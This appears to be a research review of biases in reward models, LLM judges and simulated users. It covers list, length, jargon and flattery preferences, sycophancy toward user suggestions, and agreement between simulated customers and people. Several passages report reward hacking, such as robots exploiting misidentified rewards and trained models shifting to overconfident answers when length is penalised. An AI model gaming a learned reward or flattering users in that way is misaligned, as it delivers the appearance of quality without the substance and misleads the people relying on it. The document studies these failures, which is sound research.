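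Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such patterns in 2,500 comparisons from a collection that many reward models train on. When only one of the two answers contained a list, people chose that answer 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent. A reward model with no other information about the answers would give a list a bonus of ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64 points. These figures don't show whether the bonus is a mistake, because people may like lists or good answers may contain more of them.

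### Perfect labels and a wrong reward

In simulation, researchers can rule out bad labels by generating the preferences from a known reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) did this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* for three robot tasks: touching a target with a two-jointed arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they made 324 recordings by mixing an expert's actions with varying amounts of random movement, then compared every pair to get 52,326 preferences. They trained a network to learn a reward from these preferences, then trained a robot by trial and error to maximise the learned reward.

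| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards also scored these failing robots above the successful ones, so the failures were not due to poor training by trial and error. More comparisons raised success in the feeding task from 6 per cent with 780 to 60 per cent with the full set, but made little difference in the scratching task.

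In the touching task, the inputs included joint angles and rotation speeds, which did not affect the true reward. Faster rotation went with slightly higher reward in the recordings, and the trained robot folded its arm and spun. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues removed these nuisance features. Removing them did not help in the feeding task, because there the learned reward was wrong about a feature that did affect the true reward. The spoon had nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so moving it towards the back of the head had usually been an improvement. The learned reward kept rising as the spoon went past the mouth and behind the person's head.

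The labels in these tests were correct, so the fault lies in the cues the model learned. Wrong labels can make the problem worse. In one variation, a simulated annotator got about 3 per cent of the comparisons wrong, mostly on close calls, as one would expect from the formula. The learned reward was still highly accurate on new pairs, but the robots trained with it did far worse.

Learned policies can fail in a similar way when the reward model cannot observe a cause of the preferences it is trained on. In another version of the feeding task, robots succeeded 97 per cent of the time when the reward model could observe the food, and 4 per cent when it could not. In the second case, the robots brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food.

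### Length, format and flattery

Nobody has a true reward for answers to open questions, so Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models' judgements with people's. They had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature: length, a list, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The model then rewrote the result to remove the feature, so that both answers in each pair had been rewritten. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. The test covered four reward models trained on the collection described above.

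Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs, but the cause seems to differ between features. The models chose the version with a list 89.5 per cent of the time, about as often as people did, which suggests they had correctly learned a human preference, whether or not it is a good one. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people on more than half the pairs, which points to the models relying on faulty cues.

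That diagnosis is weakened because the people who judged the pairs were not the annotators who had labelled the training data. Those annotators had slightly preferred jargon, and the models may have exaggerated that preference. A firmer test would be to have the original annotators judge the rewritten pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried *counterfactual training*. They took pairs of answers in which neither had the unwanted feature, added it to the answer people had rejected, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the answer people had chosen. This breaks the link between having the feature and being chosen. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

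Disagreement between the models and people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for flattery. The models had favoured lists about as much as people did and flattery somewhat less, so training them against these features moved them further from human preferences. Counterfactual training therefore improves a model of human judgement only if the model relies on the feature more than people do. Someone who wants a model to reward flattery less than people do may still use this training, but should not expect it to increase agreement with people.

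Attempts to remove length bias have also overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a correct answer nearly three times as long. A model that scored only correctness would rank the short and long correct answers above the wrong one equally often. The oldest model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to prevent this, were more likely to rank a correct answer below the wrong one when it was long.

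To test agreement with the user, the same study kept only questions that a reward model got right unaided, then added a suggested answer to the user's message.

| Reward model | Prefers a wrong answer the user suggested | Prefers the right answer when the user suggested it |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the oldest) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
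| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

Only the suggestion changed, so it must have caused the wrong choices. But agreement with the suggestion doesn't fully explain the oldest model's wrong choices, because even a correct suggestion often made it switch away from the right answer.

Fein and colleagues corrected the length bias by editing the network's internal activity, h. They averaged h over long answers and over short ones, and took the unit vector p pointing from one average to the other. Replacing h with h − (p·h)p removes whatever the network encodes along that direction. This worked for length and for a bias against answers that express uncertainty. It failed for the bias towards agreeing with users, because any edit that made the models less likely to accept wrong suggestions also made them less likely to accept right ones, or caused other problems.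 A user's suggestion is often good evidence, so a reward model needs to learn to weigh it against the facts, and deleting information about the suggestion does not teach the model to do so.

These tests show that the models make mistakes, but not where the mistakes came from. Annotators may have favoured answers that agreed with the user, which researchers could check by showing them the same answers with and without the suggestion. Researchers can also plant the cue in the training data, so that they know its origin. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes adding a flattering phrase to part of a preference dataset, where it became a strong but unreliable sign of the better answer, and then testing reward models on flattering wrong answers. The standard kind of reward model proved vulnerable, and the altered training data is known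 to be the source.

### Optimising against the score

A small bias in a reward model may do little harm when the model only ranks existing answers. It matters more once another system trains to raise its score. Developers usually add a penalty for straying from the original system, π₀, and the best policy under that penalty is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where x is the question, y the answer, and β the strength of the penalty. Take the bonus of 0.64 points for a list, and suppose that answers with and without lists otherwise score alike. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a list by e^6.4, or about 600. A system that used lists in 10 per cent of its answers would then use them in more than 98 per cent. Annotators who chose lists about two times in three would get them nearly every time, even if the reward model had measured their taste correctly.

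A system penalised for exploiting a known bias may find another to exploit. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against one of the Skywork reward models, deducting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens (word fragments) in an answer. They ran each setting four times.

| | No length penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
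| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the level of the original model, so the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that when length was penalized, training favored confidence instead, which fits earlier evidence that reward models give hedged answers lower scores. But the rise in confidence was small compared with the loss of accuracy elsewhere. A model trained to write less may also leave out reasoning that it needs, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of favoring confident answers.

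They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that has shifted the bias elsewhere, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The proof applies one corrected reward model to four starting systems. The fixed answers, and therefore all scores on them, are identical in the four cases, but training improves one system without adding a new bias, improves another while adding one, and makes the other two worse in different ways. The outcome depends on which answers each system tends to produce, and the fixed set contains no information about that.

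This is the reward-model version of the gap between open-loop and closed-loop evaluation, and the remedy is similar. Researchers can train a system on the corrected reward, or use that reward to select the highest-scoring of many answers, and then measure accuracy along with length, confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with all the evidence this evaluation requires.

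### Language models as judges

Most controlled tests of language-model judges change the surface of an answer and keep its content. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) states the requirement as

E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)],

where s is the judge's score and T is an edit that preserves the facts and logic of the answer x. A judge that systematically violates this is using a cue that should not matter. Whether people use it too is a separate question, and answering it requires showing them the same edits.

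Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three commercial models from 2024 and 2025 as judges: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models chose the flattering version in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of pairs. People chose it in about 50 per cent, showing no preference on average, so human taste does not explain the models' preference.

The cue can also lie outside the answer. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), judges compare two summaries while the researchers change only the labels saying what kind of program wrote each one. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tests a judge that can use tools to check an agent's work. The judge sees a record of a failed task and an unsupported claim about what went wrong, attributed to a domain expert, an automated checker, another source or nobody. The effect is the share of the error categories left over from the judge's unaided review that the claim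 leads it to add. For example, a judge that finds 2 of 12 categories unaided and 8 with the claim has added 6 of the remaining 10, an effect of 60 per cent.

Such assertions changed the judge's verdicts. This may not always be a fault, because an expert's opinion is normally evidence and a human judge would probably give it some weight too. But the judge is wrong to accept a false assertion when it can check the record.

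Some biases can be located inside the network. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), a study of 41 judges, reports that switching off a few selected components reduced the bias towards an answer's position by 33 to 54 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for randomly chosen components. Removing a direction associated with length changed the length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, leaving the judges slightly biased the other way. These interventions show that the judges' own processing produces the biases, although training on people's choices may have introduced them.

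### When a judge disagrees with experts

Low agreement with people does not by itself show that a judge uses a shortcut. The judge may lack knowledge, answer inconsistently or have defensible standards of its own, and the human labels may be unreliable. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) illustrates most of these difficulties. In it, models predicted which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. Over 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. Most models were close to chance, and each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

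The researchers who labelled the proposals at first agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. Some of these disagreements came from misread proposals. Agreement rose to 68 per cent after pairs of researchers discussed their ratings and Baig and colleagues kept only judgements made with strong confidence. It rose further when they kept only pairs of proposals with clearly different scores. A judge that failed to match the original labels was therefore not necessarily flawed.

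Two further tests do point to misleading cues. Reversing the order of the proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, although order is unrelated to quality. The other cue was the question that had prompted each proposal. The models received the same instructions as the researchers, which were not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. Yet Baig and colleagues found that, when both proposals answered the same question, this consideration seemed to drive 42 per cent of the models' written justifications. Deleting the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points.

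Only 18 pairs were of this kind, so 17 points is about three pairs. The overall scores provide some support, however. Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs with different questions, which implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. A judge that just lacked knowledge would get about 9 right on average. Scoring well below chance suggests that Fable 5 was consistently following something the researchers had disregarded.

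### Assistants playing people

A simulated user has to behave like a person, but most language models have been trained to behave as good assistants. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, with versions of the same models trained further to follow instructions, reason or process images. They tested how well each model predicted people's choices in Psych-201, a dataset of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants.

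The further training nearly always made predictions worse. The average effects were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-following, 0.14 for reasoning and 0.07 for vision. But in the Qwen family of models, the effect of instruction training grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations, even as the base models improved. More predictable answers cannot be the only reason predictions got worse, since the trained models were no better at naming the most likely human choice.

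Training models to give correct and helpful answers can remove human errors that a model of people needs. Adding personal details such as age, education and clinical diagnosis to the prompt did not restore these errors, and changed predictions by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. Centaur, which was trained on human choices, predicted new tasks 0.28 standard deviations better than the model it was built from. Binz and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to current training methods, which could be changed.

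### Simulated customers and real ones

Many tests of agents use τ-bench, in which an agent handles airline bookings or shop orders for a customer played by a language model. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in the benchmark's 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were more cooperative than the people, behaved more alike, and rated the agents too kindly. They tended to give all their details at once and seldom showed real uncertainty. When an agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course, whereas people pushed back.

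Simulated users seem to lack several causes of human behaviour. Typing takes effort, so people may wait to be asked for an order number. People also forget details, misunderstand instructions and lose patience. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to people, the best simulated user scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models did not reliably behave more like people.

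The index combines very different results. With GPT-4o as the customer, the agent's success rates at different levels of difficulty differed by an average of 9.6 percentage points from its rates with people, compared with 8.1 points between different groups of people. A simulated user can therefore give a fair estimate of success even if it talks quite unlike a customer. Training a model specially for the role does not guarantee an improvement. Four such models scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index, below the 69.5 of a general-purpose model of similar size.

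Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found larger errors on 18 shop tasks chosen to cover six levels of difficulty. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in 60 per cent of runs with simulated customers, it succeeded in 39.0 per cent of runs with people in the United States. On tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded in 30.8 per cent of runs with people. Part of the second difference is probably chance, because each task had only five simulated runs and the agent could have failed all five through bad luck. Averaged over all six levels, the agent's success rate was 50 per cent with simulated customers and 45.2 per cent with people, because the errors largely cancelled out.

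The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) than with speakers of Standard American English, at 39.4 per cent against 50.6 per cent, and the simulated customers represented AAVE speakers less accurately. Replacing only the model that played the customer raised the agent's success rate on the full set of shop tasks from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent, which a developer could mistake for an improvement in the agent.

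An unrealistic customer can also remove part of the test. *UserProxyBench* (2026) gives the example of a simulated user who volunteers a phone number before the agent asks. The agent then earns the same reward without having to find out what it needs. An agent trained with such customers could come to depend on their helpfulness, much as the agent in CoinRun came to depend on the coin's position.

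These differences may not matter for some purposes. According to *MirrorBench* (2026), earlier work found that simulated users with personal profiles ranked assistants in much the same order as people did in mathematics tutoring and document writing. A simulator that overrates every assistant by the same amount can still rank them correctly.

The people in these studies were themselves paid to follow a script, and none of them stood to lose a flight or a refund, so real customers may differ from the simulated ones even more. The comparisons show that simulated users behave differently from people, but they seldom isolate a cause. To do that, researchers could insert the same agent mistake into matched conversations with people and with simulated users, and compare how often each group objects. Repeating the test with customers who have their own money at stake would show whether paid participants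 are a good standard for judging simulated users.
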